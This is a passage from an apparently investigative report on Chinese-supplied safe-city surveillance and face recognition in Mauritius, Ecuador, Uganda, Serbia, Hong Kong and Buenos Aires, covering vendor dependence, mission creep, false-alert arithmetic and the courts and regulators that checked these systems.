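Huawei called the report unfounded and said its staff had not done any of this. The Ugandan and Zambian governments also denied it. But a spokesman for Zambia's ruling party told the paper that the telecommunications regulator worked with Huawei to track down people who spread fake news. His statement supports the claim of cooperation but not the claim of hacking. No court has tested either account.

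The Journal didn't allege that Huawei had spied for China. It found no evidence that executives in China knew what the technicians were doing, or that any special feature of Huawei's equipment made the spying possible. Phone hacking also differs from watching public cameras. If the report is accurate, the customer was in charge, and the supplier provided skilled people who did what the local officers couldn't. Inspecting the software would never reveal this. Overseers would need a record of which foreign staff worked at the police headquarters, who instructed them and which accounts they used.

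A separate risk is that the supplier spies for its own government. Gagliardone accepts that China might one day press its companies to hand over sensitive information, but warns against assuming that private companies already serve the state. Some of their strategies may even conflict with Beijing's. Gagliardone adds that US intelligence had already exploited American companies, including Cisco, Facebook and Google, as Edward Snowden's leaks revealed. Such access to the safe-city systems discussed here is possible but unproven.

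### Why it is hard to leave

The tie to a supplier often begins with a loan that requires the borrower to hire Chinese companies. Gagliardone notes that some of those companies later won surveillance contracts in the same markets on their own. This lending practice is documented, but the Mauritian loan agreement is secret, so it is unknown whether it had such a condition. Kasenally infers from how Chinese lenders usually work that it probably did.

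Leaving the Mauritian arrangement would be expensive. Mauritius Telecom took a twenty-year loan from the Export-Import Bank of China, starting in April 2018, and the government guaranteed it. If the police cancelled their leases, the company would lose the lease income, and the state would owe the bank whatever the company couldn't repay.

The cost of leaving can be put more exactly. Suppose the police want to replace the cameras and command centre after seven years, when D = $280.8 million in fees is still to come. Let k be the share of those fees that they would owe even after cancelling, and R the cost of a replacement system for the remaining thirteen years. Leaving is cheaper only if

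R + kD < D, or R < (1 − k)D

If half the fees were still due, the replacement would have to cost less than about $140 million. If all of them were due, no replacement could be cheap enough. This share, k, depends on the cancellation terms, which the government hasn't published. It is one of the most useful numbers an auditor could ask for, and it should be known before anyone signs.

Technical ties add to R. A rival company may be able to reuse the poles, cables and perhaps the cameras, but new recognition software needs new templates made from the original pictures. The police also have to retrain staff and move years of stored video without losing records that courts may need. The central software is therefore the hardest part to replace. If Sunassy is right about the two bidders, though, the Mauritian tender of 2026 shows that a government can at least seek competing offers for it. The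 choice of supplier will matter more if Mauritius adds artificial intelligence to the system, which its government was considering in July 2026, according to Le Defi Media Group's *Safe City et intelligence artificielle*.

Maintenance keeps the supplier involved after installation. In Nairobi, Huawei was to build and maintain the system, including 116 radio base stations and two data centres, according to Domino Theory. The same article cites Alvin Camba and Jessica Liao's argument that Chinese AI systems make buyers dependent on cloud centres in China, so countries like Kenya can't audit them independently. Their argument is based on the technology's design, and the article gives no example of an audit that failed for that reason. If Nairobi's police data sits in the two centres Huawei built, Kenyan inspectors could at least enter them, but they would still need logins and staff who understood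 the system without Huawei's help.

Software updates are a less obvious form of control. A new version of the recognition software can produce different similarity scores for the same pair of faces, so a threshold that gave one false alert per thousand passers-by may give three after the update. The acceptance test was then done on software the police no longer use. Updates also repair security holes, so refusing them isn't a good answer. A buyer can require notice of each update, try it on a separate copy of the system and repeat the accuracy test before installing it. It can also allow remote connections only for approved repairs, record what the engineer does and close the connection afterwards.

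### Training the supplier's software on local faces

The supplier may also want the face images a safe-city system collects for its own use. Developers improve face recognition by training it on many pictures of each person, and software trained mostly on one population tends to make more mistakes with others. A company that has trained its software mostly on Chinese faces would therefore benefit from a large collection of African ones.

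Foreign Policy reported in 2018 that Zimbabwe had agreed to send pictures of its citizens to CloudWalk, a face-recognition company from Guangzhou, in exchange for technology for a national face-recognition programme. The pictures would help CloudWalk's software recognise people with darker skin. There seems to be no public confirmation that Zimbabwe ever sent them.

Such an exchange could benefit the people in the pictures, because a lower error rate means fewer wrongful stops. But nobody asked them, and they can't replace their faces as they would a stolen password. The company could also sell the improved software anywhere.

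The same thing could happen on a small scale without any agreement between governments. When police report that the software keeps confusing two people, an engineer may ask for the pictures to find out why. Pictures of such failures are especially useful for training. A contract can prevent this by requiring engineers to examine the pictures on the operator's computers and banning the use of those pictures for any other product.

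### An algorithm without a maker

The city of Buenos Aires wouldn't name the maker of the SRFP's algorithm and refused to tell Judge Gallardo how it worked. An employee of the integrator, Danaide, refused to talk even under oath, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund article. The article also cites media reports that Danaide won the contract six minutes after the city published the tender. If that's true, the city had probably chosen the company beforehand, though the article reports no explanation for the speed.

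Companies have good reason to protect their code from competitors, but the maker's name and the software's version number would reveal very little of it. A judge who knew them could check whether NIST had tested that algorithm, whether it made more mistakes with some groups than others, and whether the maker still supported it. The refusal prevented these simple checks as well as more difficult ones.

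Reading the source code of a modern face-recognition program doesn't reveal how often it will confuse two strangers, because the program learns most of its behaviour from training pictures and stores the result as millions of numbers. An inspector can measure the program's accuracy without the maker's help, as long as the operator cooperates. The inspector estimates the catch rate by putting volunteers on the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. To estimate the false-match rate, the inspector loads the faces of people known to be elsewhere, such as volunteers in another city, and counts the alerts, all of which must be wrong. If 30,000 people pass and nobody triggers an alert, the false-match rate for a list of that length is very likely below one in 10,000.

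## How does the use of a system widen after installation?

Mission creep is the use of a system for purposes, people or agencies beyond those the government stated when it approved the system. An accuracy test describes a system on the day of the test, but the police can use the same equipment differently the next day.

An operator can widen a system's use in five main ways: switching on a dormant function, adding people to the watchlist, sharing the feed with other agencies, linking the system to new databases, and using it to monitor a new kind of conduct. Evidence for the best-known cases ranges from police statements to rumour.

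### Mauritius: a function waiting for pictures

Mauritius bought its system to tackle crime, emergencies and traffic, and by June 2020 the police had not yet used its face recognition. According to L'Express, Prime Minister Jugnauth told parliament in a written answer that the police would use it to track "wanted persons, habitual criminals and missing persons", and also after a crime. Trained officers would first upload the pictures.

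The decisive step was therefore an upload that police officers could do at their desks. Jugnauth mentioned no new law and no approval from outside the police. His words are strong evidence that the plan existed, but there seems to be no public confirmation that the police have carried it out.

Two of Jugnauth's three categories are fairly clear, since a court can say who is wanted and a family can say who is missing. "Habitual criminals" is much vaguer. It could include people who have served their sentences and whom nobody is looking for, and the police could widen it without changing any rule. In Buenos Aires, the law restricted the watchlist, but auditors still found thousands of entries that matched neither of the warrant lists they had.

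A vague category also means more false alerts, because it lets the police add more people to the list. With the earlier one-in-40-million chance of a false match per comparison, a list of 1,000 wanted people produces about 25 false alerts per million passers-by. If the police add 20,000 people with old convictions, the list produces about 525.

The list could grow much further if the police used the photographs taken for national identity cards. Mauritius's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the state could not keep a database of the fingerprints it collected for the cards. The government erased the prints of more than 900,000 people but continued to collect photographs. Jugnauth, who had brought one of the two court cases while in opposition, told parliament in June 2020 that no part of the safe-city system used the identity databases. His statement doesn't bind the next government, and no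 court has yet decided whether the 2015 reasoning covers faces.

### Ecuador: the intelligence agency gets the feed

Ecuador began installing its emergency and camera network, ECU-911, in 2011. The Chinese state company CEIEC built it with Huawei, and the government promoted it as a way to reduce murders and drug dealing, according to *Hecho en China y exportado a Ecuador*, a summary by Mexico's national university (UNAM). Officially, the footage went to the police, who reviewed it by eye. *Made in China, Exported to the World*, a New York Times investigation (Mozur, Kessel and Chan, 2019), found that it also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a long record of following, intimidating and attacking political opponents under President Rafael Correa.

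The evidence that the agency had the feed is strong. The reporters found it in the agency's bunker, when Kessel (2019) touched what looked like a dimmer switch before an interview with an intelligence chief. Correa's successor, Lenín Moreno, said the same month that the previous government had used ECU-911 for espionage, according to Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022). Moreno had fallen out with Correa and had a reason to blame him, but the Times described the feed as still running almost two years into Moreno's presidency.

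It is less clear what the agency did with the pictures. Mario Pazmiño, a retired colonel and critic of Correa's government, told the Times that ECU-911 worked directly with the intelligence service and with those who persecuted political and social figures, according to Ecuador Times. This is one man's testimony, and nobody has published a log tying a particular search to a particular victim. It isn't public who approved the connection, and none of these accounts mentions a law authorising it.

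Later extensions of ECU-911 were at least public. In August 2024 the service announced that it could use private cameras and drones under certain conditions. A presidential decree then put city governments' cameras under its control and asked it to add real-time recognition of faces and number plates, according to Primicias' *Cámaras de videovigilancia de los municipios serán controladas por el ECU 911*. Its publication allowed people to dispute it. ECU-911 later accused the city of Guayaquil of blocking 16,000 cameras and complained to prosecutors, according to Primicias' *El ECU 911 asegura que 16.000 cámaras de vigilancia de Guayaquil fueron bloqueadas*.

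An order to widen a system's use doesn't ensure that the system can support it. More than 17 percent of ECU-911's cameras stopped working in the decline that began in 2022, according to autonomia.digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026). The same article says that a 2026 resolution set new rules for face recognition and data retention. Oversight of the intelligence service may be harder to improve. Derechos Digitales' *Analisis Proyecto de Ley Inteligencia Ecuador 2025* criticised a bill that would let legislators question the service only about its objectives, targets and indicators. That limit might exclude questions about who watched which camera.

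### Uganda: number plates become trackers

Uganda's cameras and its vehicle trackers come from different suppliers. The government bought the cameras from Huawei in 2019 for $126 million, and in 2021 it signed an agreement for the trackers with Joint Stock Company Global Security, a firm registered in Russia. According to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda rights concerns over license plate tracking* (2023), the idea of tracking vehicles goes back to a 2018 security plan that followed killings of prominent people by gunmen on motorcycles. President Yoweri Museveni said then that electronic plates would help the police find the owners of vehicles seen at crime scenes.

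The project that started in November 2023 went much further by letting the police command centre follow registered vehicles in real time through a device with a SIM card. Mwine Mpaka, the committee chair in a parliamentary inquiry, has since confirmed that the plate itself can't be tracked, so tracking depends on a separate device inside the vehicle. A transport ministry spokeswoman told Human Rights Watch that the project would also bring cameras that recognise plates and faces, to complement the police network.

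The ministry is now linking the vehicle register to owners' phone numbers and email addresses. Ludger (2026), in *Uganda is tracking its vehicles, but there's no law that says who can look*, an opinion article for the research group Thraets, calls the aim reasonable because the command centre could then contact owners if someone tampered with their plates. But a record of a car's movements reveals much more when it is linked to a name and phone number. Ludger found no published rules on who may search the system or how long it keeps location histories. Wanyama (2026), in *CIPESA Submits Comments to Parliament on Uganda's Digital Number Plate Project*, adds that the government has published no impact assessment, which would set out the project's need, risks and safeguards.

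Other links are less certain. *Uganda is using Huawei's facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020), a Quartz article republished by Yahoo, reports that the authorities planned that year to connect the Huawei system to the tax and immigration agencies, but the plan doesn't prove that a working connection exists.

A parliamentary committee concluded in May 2023 that the government had failed to check the Russian company properly. That October, the deputy speaker gave a second inquiry to a classified committee whose report only a few officials would see. The 2026 inquiry, by contrast, has held public hearings. In October the former internal affairs minister, Kahinda Otafiire, told it that the police, who use the trackers, had played no part in buying the system (Parliament of Uganda, 2026).

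The trackers seem useful. A police director told the committee that officers had recovered 337 of 375 stolen vehicles, and MPs went to the command centre to test the system with their own plates. Mpaka said afterwards that cars and motorbikes could be tracked and that nobody opposed the project, according to allAfrica's *Parliament Verifies Digital Number Plate Tracking Works* (2026). The 90 percent recovery rate would be more informative if the police had also given the rate for vehicles without trackers. Still, finding stolen cars, unlike fining drivers, is close to the purpose Museveni announced in 2018.

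### Uganda: from crime to speeding

In June 2025 the transport ministry began fining drivers automatically, using cameras and number-plate recognition. New regulations had cut the speed limit in many urban areas to 30 kilometres an hour and raised fines to as much as 600,000 shillings. A road-safety advocate compared this with typical monthly earnings of about 300,000 after tax. Drivers who did not pay within 72 hours faced a surcharge. The leader of the opposition, Joel Ssenyonyi, complained that people with unpaid tickets could not renew their licences or leave the country.

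Within days, the ministry suspended the automatic fines. The transport minister, Edward Katumba Wamala, defended them as a road-safety measure. Museveni said the plates were "not about fines" but "anti-crime". He said the confusion arose because the government hadn't had the money for the plates and had told the Russian firm that they would recover the cost from drivers who made mistakes. The Independent's *Inside Uganda's Speed-Limit Regulation U-Turn* also quotes Ronald Amanyire, a road-safety expert at the ministry, as saying that the placement of the cameras put revenue ahead of safety.

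This is the best-documented financial motive for mission creep among these cases. The case also shows that a legal basis doesn't by itself settle what a system is for, since the president and the minister gave different purposes for the equipment even though the regulations were in force.

allAfrica's *Govt Explains Gaps Behind Month-Long Suspension of EPS Auto* reports that the ministry acknowledged duplicated and misattributed fines, which stemmed largely from errors in synchronising police records with the new system. Officers continued to issue tickets themselves during the suspension. The Observer's *Police admit traffic system issues fines to wrong vehicles* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the police admitted some of these tickets had gone to the wrong motorists because officers mistyped plate numbers.

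The one-month suspension was still in place in November 2026, though the ministry planned to bring back a revised scheme. By then, an association of professional drivers was asking for the cameras to return, with transparent procedures. Road deaths had risen from 5,144 in 2024 to 5,383 in 2025, according to Ochwo (2026), in *Uganda's 2,000 traffic officers unable to enforce road regulations*. The drivers' appeal suggests that many of the objections in 2025 were to how the ministry introduced the fines, and that the same use of the cameras might be acceptable on better terms.

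### Cameras and protests

According to Nyabiage, researchers at the Institute of Development Studies said that African governments frequently turned these systems against political opponents and peaceful dissidents. The public evidence of this is much stronger for Uganda than for Kenya or Mozambique.

When Uganda installed the Huawei cameras, opposition leaders warned that the police would use them against demonstrators. In 2019 the police spokesman, Fred Enanga, denied that the police were using the technology to monitor opposition figures, according to Fierce Sensors' *Uganda confirms its use of Huawei facial recognition technology*. In November 2020, the arrest of the presidential candidate Bobi Wine set off protests in which at least 45 people died. Enanga then said that commanders were trying to identify "protesters and looters", and that detectives were using public and private CCTV,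 number-plate readers and facial recognition. The police had arrested 836 people and charged 362, according to New Vision's *Over 800 held as police intensifies hunt for rioters*.

Without a log, a public statement by the operator is about the best evidence available, but this one doesn't show how many of the 836 the cameras helped to find. The Observer's *Huawei on the spot for tracking Bobi Wine protesters* (2020) claimed that the police had arrested more than 1,000 people after tracking them with face recognition, which goes beyond what Enanga said. An unnamed Huawei official told the newspaper that the company's work ended with installation and that its staff had not helped to find protesters.

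Some of those arrested were suspected of attacking police officers or trying to burn down a petrol station. Looking for them fits the original purpose of fighting crime, but looking for people because they had protested does not. Enanga grouped the two together, and there is no sign that a new law or court order separated them.

In Belgrade, the government said the Huawei cameras would reduce crime. Opposition groups alleged in 2019 that the police were leaking video of protests to friendly media, which published the pictures with participants' names. The police denied any abuse of the system, according to CBS News' *Chinese facial recognition tech installed in nations vulnerable to abuse*. President Aleksandar Vučić boasted that the police could count "each head" at a demonstration, but counting a crowd doesn't require identifying anyone. The published images could have come from other cameras,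 so the leak remains an allegation without the original files.

The evidence is better for the protests against a lithium mine in late 2021, when plainclothes officers filmed the crowds and the authorities issued more than 1,000 fines. The data-protection commissioner's inspection found that the police had not used face recognition, though many people had suspected it, and RFE/RL's investigation found no instance of it either. According to court records, officers in one police station watched the footage on a screen and pointed out people they knew. Others searched social media, and some testified that they had quotas. Judges threw out several cases because the police couldn't prove that they had told people about the filming.

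The police had therefore used video against protesters without face recognition, the software that critics feared most. Officers in the crowd seem to have done much of the filming, so it doesn't prove that the police misused the fixed safe-city network. Serbia had no law that allowed face recognition, which was also the subject of a longer legal dispute. But a ban on that software alone would not have covered this use of video.

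Kenya offers the weakest evidence of cameras being used for protest surveillance. According to Coda Story, the government installed its system after the 2013 attack on Nairobi's Westgate shopping centre, in which 67 people died, and the country had no data-protection law until 2019. The government also wanted to pool footage from public and private cameras in one database. Gathecha (2025) reports in *Surveillance, Power, and Participation* that people who criticised the government online during the 2024 protests against a tax bill faced threats, abductions and, in several cases, killings. Gathecha adds that phone companies in Africa have often handed over user data or helped to track people's locations.

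None of this shows that the safe-city cameras found anybody. Tracking a phone requires spyware or help from a phone company, and it leaves different records from a camera search. There seems to be no public evidence that the police used the Huawei network to identify protesters in 2024 or 2025. They may have done so, since outsiders can't see the searches. But a complaint about the wrong system would send investigators to the wrong records.

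Wakabi told CIVICUS that the reported placement of cameras in opposition areas of Mozambique suggests targeting. But some opposition strongholds, such as Beira and Quelimane, are cities, where governments usually install cameras. A fair test would compare the number of cameras in places with similar crime and population but different voting records. Even if the test showed political targeting, that would be a bias in the system's original design rather than a later widening of its use.

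### Hong Kong announces its plans

Hong Kong is a useful comparison, though not an export case, because officials announced in advance that they would widen the system's use. The police launched their SmartView network in April 2024, in public places with high crime and many pedestrians. A year later it was counting crowds and reading number plates. The security chief, Chris Tang, told lawmakers in 2025 that the technology "will naturally be applied to people", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

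RTHK's *Police eye year-end facial recognition use in CCTVs* (2025) reported that the Hong Kong police first aimed to have face recognition by the end of 2025. They switched it on across the network on 16 November 2026. By then they had more than 10,000 cameras, with 60,000 planned by 2028, and were preparing to connect cameras in shopping centres.

The Hong Kong police also announced limits. Only a small number of trained officers may use the function, a supervisor must approve each use, and the system logs every operation for review. Officers must check any match by other means before acting on it. The police told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that they keep footage for up to 31 days and face-recognition data for up to 180 days (Zhao, 2026, *Hong Kong's AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security*). These limits are more specific than anything Jugnauth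 promised in Mauritius, but they appear to be police procedures, which the police could change, and the officers' own force reviews the logs.

The stated purposes are also broad, including national security and public order, which in Hong Kong can cover political activity. The police say that the privacy commissioner saw no legal problem with connecting the shopping-centre cameras. *香港銳眼計劃的臉部辨識與商場鏡頭接入* (anoni.net, 2026), a community-run digest of local press reports, found no public statement to that effect from the commissioner's office. In general guidance issued in October 2025, the office said that people don't usually expect CCTV to recognise and track them, so an operator needs a strong justification.

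Legislators had a chance to examine the expansion in February 2026, when the government asked them to support one-off spending of HK$4.07 billion on the next phases. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Development of the Territory-wide Closed-Circuit Television System under the "SmartView" programme* (2026) describes AI that would help to identify wanted people early, but never uses the words "facial recognition". The plan was already public, but leaving out the term was a poor way to ask for approval of the most sensitive function. The council's power to refuse is also weaker in practice than on paper, because electoral rules introduced in 2021 keep most opposition candidates out.

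### When wider use is welcome

Supporters of wider use can fairly argue that a government can't foresee every benefit of a camera network, and that residents may want uses nobody mentioned at the start. For example, the Hong Kong police share video with the drainage department so that it can watch for flooding, according to the Hong Kong Government (2025). This gives another agency access to the feed, but its engineers don't need to identify passersby to monitor water in an underpass.

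The search for missing people is a harder test because it does require face recognition. During a trial in October 2026, the Hong Kong police loaded a photograph of a man in his eighties who had gone missing from a care home. They found him within an hour and a half of the report. For such live searches, the police want the family to supply a recent picture and give permission.

False alerts would be rare in this use because the watchlist is short. With the same one-in-40-million chance of a false match, a search for one face among a million passers-by would produce a false alert only about once in 40 searches. An old or blurred photograph would make matching less accurate, and an officer might lower the match threshold to compensate, which would produce more false alerts. But a mistaken alert would probably lead to a polite question rather than detention.

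The stored data is a bigger concern than the alerts. Press reports say that the Hong Kong police can use data kept for 180 days to find when and where a person passed a camera, even after the footage is deleted. The reports don't make clear whether the data covers everyone or only people the police have searched for. If it covers everyone, the network holds a six-month record of people's movements. Finding the missing man is a poor justification for that record, because the police could find him by live matching against a list containing only him and delete everyone else's templates at once.

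The benefits of one use don't justify every use of the same function. A government that wants to find missing people can approve face recognition for a list of missing people without approving it for every purpose.

### Approved extension or mission creep?

An extension counts as approved if someone with the power to refuse it agreed to the specific new use before it began. By this standard, the cases differ as follows.

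| Wider use | Who decided | Rule published beforehand | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius: face recognition | Prime minister announced it; police would load the pictures | Written answer to parliament, no new law reported | Strong for the plan, none that it has begun |
| Ecuador: feed to intelligence agency | Not public | None reported | Strong for access, weaker for persecution |
| Ecuador: city cameras and recognition, 2024 | President | Decree | Strong for the order, unclear what works |
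| Uganda: search for protesters, 2020 | Police | None reported | Strong, but the number found is unknown |
| Uganda: vehicle tracking, 2023 | Government | No access rules published | Strong; MPs tested it |
| Uganda: automatic fines, 2025 | Transport ministry | Speed-limit regulations | Strong, including the ministry's admissions |
| Belgrade: leaked protest footage, 2019 | Police, if the allegation is true | None reported | Weak, and the police deny it |
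| Kenya: cameras used to find protesters | Unknown | None reported | None public |
| Hong Kong: face recognition, 2026 | Police, with funding put to legislators | Police procedures | Strong |

The feed to Ecuador's intelligence agency and Uganda's search for protesters are the clearest cases of mission creep. Hong Kong's case is closer to an approved extension, because the police announced the use beforehand and set limits, but probably nobody independent could have refused it. Uganda's fines had a published rule but no agreed purpose.

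Requiring approval first means that somebody has to state the new purpose, and people can argue about it, before the police come to depend on it. A parliament can still vote for something oppressive. Because an unapproved use can also save a life, emergencies need a faster route, such as a judge's permission for one search, which would have been enough for the missing man.

An approval should also be limited to a particular list, agency and database, because a general approval for "public safety" would permit nearly all of the uses in the table. Any change to these should require a new impact assessment, and a change to the list should also require a new accuracy test. Giving each extension an end date also helps. If the approval lapses after two years unless the operator shows what the new use achieved and how many people it led police to stop by mistake, the police have to justify continuing.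 Critics can then challenge the use without having to discover it first.

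## Which outside checks have stopped or changed a system?

Outsiders appear to have kept face recognition switched off for years in two of the best-documented deployments, Belgrade and Buenos Aires. In Belgrade, outsiders objected before the police started using it, but the evidence that it is off comes mostly from the police. In Buenos Aires, the police had already used it for a year, and a court was able to inspect the system.

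### Serbia: cameras first, law later

The Serbian interior ministry began talks with Huawei in 2011 and signed a memorandum with it in 2014, according to *Biometrics in Belgrade*, a 2021 Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung report. In early 2019 the interior minister and the police director announced 1,000 cameras for 800 sites in Belgrade, able to recognise faces and number plates. Staff of the SHARE Foundation, the digital-rights group that led the opposition to the cameras, wrote the report.

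SHARE Foundation's *Living under the watchful eye* lists the ministry's replies to the foundation's requests for documents. The ministry said everything about the procurement was confidential. The police director had said on television that the police chose the sites after a broad analysis of crime in Belgrade, but the ministry replied that no document contained that analysis or the locations. When SHARE asked for the impact assessment, the ministry answered that the law requiring one did not apply yet.

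By its own account, Huawei had installed more than 100 cameras before Serbia's new data-protection law took effect on 21 August 2019. The law didn't regulate video surveillance specifically, because the justice ministry had wanted a separate law for that, which nobody had drafted. The post of data-protection commissioner was also vacant for months, from the end of one commissioner's term in December 2018 until Milan Marinović took over in mid-2019. "They first bought the equipment and then tried to legalize it," Andrej Petrovski of SHARE told RFE/RL.

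From August 2019, anyone planning large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places had to write an impact assessment first. If it showed a high risk, they had to ask the commissioner for an opinion before starting, according to *Digitalni nadzor u javnim ustanovama* (2026), a report by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network (BIRN).

The ministry sent its first assessment in September 2019, and the commissioner found that it didn't meet the law's requirements. Three civil-society groups reached the same conclusion. SHARE Foundation's *Unlawful video surveillance with face recognition in Belgrade* explains that the ministry had overestimated the cameras' effect on crime by using research selectively, and had not shown that the system was necessary or proportionate. The full analysis from the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy (BCBP, 2020) adds that the ministry cited countries that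 rely heavily on cameras and ignored the growing number that were restricting them. The assessment also contradicted what police officials were telling the press.

The second assessment arrived in April 2020, during the pandemic state of emergency. It described a system of 8,100 cameras, including some on uniforms and vehicles, that would detect the face of everyone who walked past. It mentioned "profiling" without explaining the term, and under the plan the police could have shared data with loosely defined "authorised recipients". The commissioner rejected it too, because documents were missing and no law allowed the police to process biometric data from cameras in public places.

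SHARE's staff describe the commissioner's approval as a legal requirement. BIRN's summary mentions only a duty to ask for an opinion, and on that reading rejecting the assessment would not by itself forbid anything. The missing legal basis was probably the bigger obstacle, because the ministry could rewrite a poor assessment itself but needed parliament to pass a law, which meant a public consultation.

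### Two draft laws

In 2021 the ministry drafted a police law that would have supplied the missing legal basis by allowing biometric surveillance of public places throughout Serbia. The public had three weeks to comment. SHARE Foundation's *Total surveillance law proposed in Serbia* reports that European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, wrote to the government that the draft was incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Gwendoline Delbos-Corfield, a French Green member of the European Parliament, called on the government to withdraw the articles on biometric mass surveillance. The minister withdrew the whole draft that September.

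The ministry then consulted its critics. SHARE Foundation's *Biometrics again in the Draft Law on Internal Affairs* (2022) lists seven meetings between September 2021 and November 2022, two of them about new drafts of the impact assessment. The ministry accepted some of SHARE's comments but, in SHARE's view, did not address the essential problems.

SHARE Foundation's *What are the provisions of new policing draft laws* describes the next draft law, from December 2022, which was more precise about what the police could do. The cameras would have collected biometric data from everyone they filmed, without a court order, and the police would have kept the face pictures for 72 hours. Officers could have searched them to find a suspect, or a missing victim, in any crime that the state prosecutes on its own initiative. Live searches would have been limited to certain places or people. In a retrospective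 search, officers could have compared an unknown face with the ministry's other databases, or traced where a known person had been.

Marinović worried about uses like the comparison with other databases. He told RFE/RL in 2022 that the police have one database of criminals and missing people and another of ordinary people, built from identity cards and passports. He wouldn't agree to any law until the ministry showed how it would keep the two apart. In Buenos Aires, the security ministry had used its access to the civil registry to look up more than 7 million people.

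The government withdrew this draft too, on 26 December 2022, and promised "broad consultations", according to SHARE Foundation's *Round two of the battle against mass biometric surveillance*. SHARE called it a victory. Its campaign surely helped, but Serbia is also a candidate for EU membership. In 2021 an EU spokesperson, Ana Pisonero, said that Serbia had put biometric processing on hold until it changed its laws, after discussions with the EU (Gomez, 2021, *Should citizens in Belgrade be concerned by newly installed surveillance cameras?*). It isn't clear whether the campaign or the EU had more influence.

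### Has recognition ever been on?

Serbian officials have given different explanations for why face recognition is not in use. In May 2021 a police ministry official, Slobodan Nedeljković, told a parliamentary hearing that it was not in use partly because the commissioner had found no legal basis for it. That explanation leaves open whether the police had the software. According to Global Voices' *The future of mass surveillance in Serbia* (2023), the government's standing answer is that it never acquired the software and uses the cameras as ordinary CCTV.

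After the lithium-mine protests of 27 November and 4 December 2021, Marinović's office checked whether the police had used facial recognition. The account published by the Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection (2022), Marinović's full title, describes a limited check. On 13 January 2022 his inspectors visited the ministry's headquarters and the Belgrade police, took statements and read files. The devices seen filming protesters turned out to be Huawei EP821 handheld radios with built-in cameras, which the ministry said could not recognise faces. The account does not mention any examination of the ministry's servers. The commissioner concluded that he "did not establish" that the police had used the technology, which is weaker than finding that they had not.

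The inspectors also looked at how the police had identified the people they fined. In a random selection of Belgrade cases, they found that officers had looked at identity documents. Police elsewhere in Serbia issued 1,653 of the 1,782 penalty notices. For those, the commissioner relied on notices that people had posted online, and concluded that officers had recognised the protesters by direct observation. But RFE/RL saw dozens of fines sent by post that cited video footage as the means of identification, and court records confirmed the practice at one station.

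A random check can easily miss a practice like this. If officers had used video in 5 percent of cases, a sample of 20 files would include none of those cases about 36 percent of the time, and a sample of 60 would include none less than 5 percent of the time. The commissioner didn't publish the sample size.

In June 2026 an anonymous source in Serbia's interior ministry said the ministry had bought and installed two recognition programs, according to The Geopost's *Serbia copies Russia and Iran to track dissidents* (2026). One is FindFace, made by NtechLab, the Russian firm that reportedly supplied the algorithm in Buenos Aires. The other is NeoFace Watch, made by the Japanese company NEC. Neither the ministry nor the developers answered requests for comment. The Geopost is based in Kosovo, whose independence Serbia rejects, so its coverage of the Serbian government deserves some caution.

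Some evidence supports the article. The ministry's 2019 procurement plan listed an NEC face-recognition system, though the ministry never published a tender. The same year, the technology nonprofit Qurium found a FindFace server in Serbia, and in 2020 NtechLab's co-founder named Serbia, Argentina and Brazil as places where the firm had clients. None of this establishes that the police run either program on live video from the Belgrade cameras, since detectives could be using them to search photographs. An inspector with access to the licences, servers and search records could find out, but the ministry holds them all.

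### What the 2026 drafts leave out

In April 2026 the ministry was consulting on a new police law and a separate law on police data. In *Komentar na Nacrt zakona o obradi podataka o ličnosti*, Pejić Nikić (2026), a senior researcher at the Belgrade Centre for Security Policy, praised the ministry for removing the most disputed provisions on biometric surveillance from the data law.

The rest of the comment is critical. The consultation opened at the end of a working week and ran over public holidays, at the same time as the consultation on the police law, which has nearly 300 articles. Three articles of the data law set a minimum time for the police to keep data, although the general data-protection law calls for a maximum. The chapter on safeguards has one article, which lists the measures without describing them and leaves the details to the minister. The government planned to adopt the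 laws by the end of June 2026.

Serbian law generally forbids processing biometric data, so removing the biometric provisions leaves recognition without a legal basis. But if the ministry really has installed two recognition programs, the removal also leaves no law that specifically requires a log of their searches or sets out who may use them.

On 30 July the justice ministry published a draft of a new general data-protection law, with 175 articles instead of 102. According to Mijatovic, in *Serbia's draft Personal Data Protection Law*, it would regulate video surveillance in detail for the first time and limit the storage of footage to six months. High-risk AI systems would need an impact assessment and the commissioner's opinion. A separate part of the law would cover the police, and the general rules would apply to them only secondarily. The effect on police cameras therefore depends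 on how the two parts interact.

Marinović, who twice refused the ministry, finished his seven-year term four days before the draft appeared, so someone else will apply the new rules. As he left, he called for a new law and better protection of personal data, according to the Serbian broadcaster RTS. Vreme's *Veštačka inteligencija po srpskoj meri* reports that Serbia is also due to get an AI law modelled on the EU's by the end of 2026. The EU's act lets police use live face recognition in some exceptional cases, so a close copy could reopen the question that the government dropped in 2022.

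### Buenos Aires: suing on everyone's behalf

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Buenos Aires stopped using its system in April 2020 because pandemic masks made it less effective, and the digital-rights group ODIA sued that December. The court was therefore mainly deciding whether the city could switch the system back on.

ODIA used an amparo, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. It had to show that such a right faced an actual or imminent threat, that the authorities had acted in a clearly illegal or arbitrary way, and that a court could fix the problem within a reasonable time. It did not have to show that the cameras had harmed any of its members. Argentine courts recognise individual rights, rights over collective goods, and individual interests shared by many people. The trial court counted privacy and data protection as collective goods, so anyone representing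 people who might walk past the cameras could sue.

A stricter rule would have kept most people out of court, because people usually don't find out that the software has scanned their faces. The European Court of Human Rights faced the same problem in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a case about phone interception. Russian law offered a remedy only to people who could prove their calls had been intercepted, but the authorities didn't tell people about the interceptions. The court found the law inadequate.

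Buenos Aires's public security law required a register of all video surveillance systems. It also required the security ministry to send a yearly report to a special legislative committee and to the Public Defender on the software's technical features, any changes to it and the reasons for the cameras' locations. Almost two years after the launch, the city had not registered the databases and the committee did not exist. The ministry had invited the Public Defender to audit the system but signed the agreement only in March 2020, a month before the city suspended the system.

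The judge, Roberto Gallardo, suspended the system in April 2022 and had its records seized. The forensic report arrived in early July. CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires* says that the city's Superior Court removed Gallardo just when the report had given him what he needed to decide. CELS, which was a party to the case, suggests that the report and the removal were connected, but the formal ground was alleged bias. The evidence was already in the file, and his successor, Elena Liberatori, used it, which reduced the effect of his removal.

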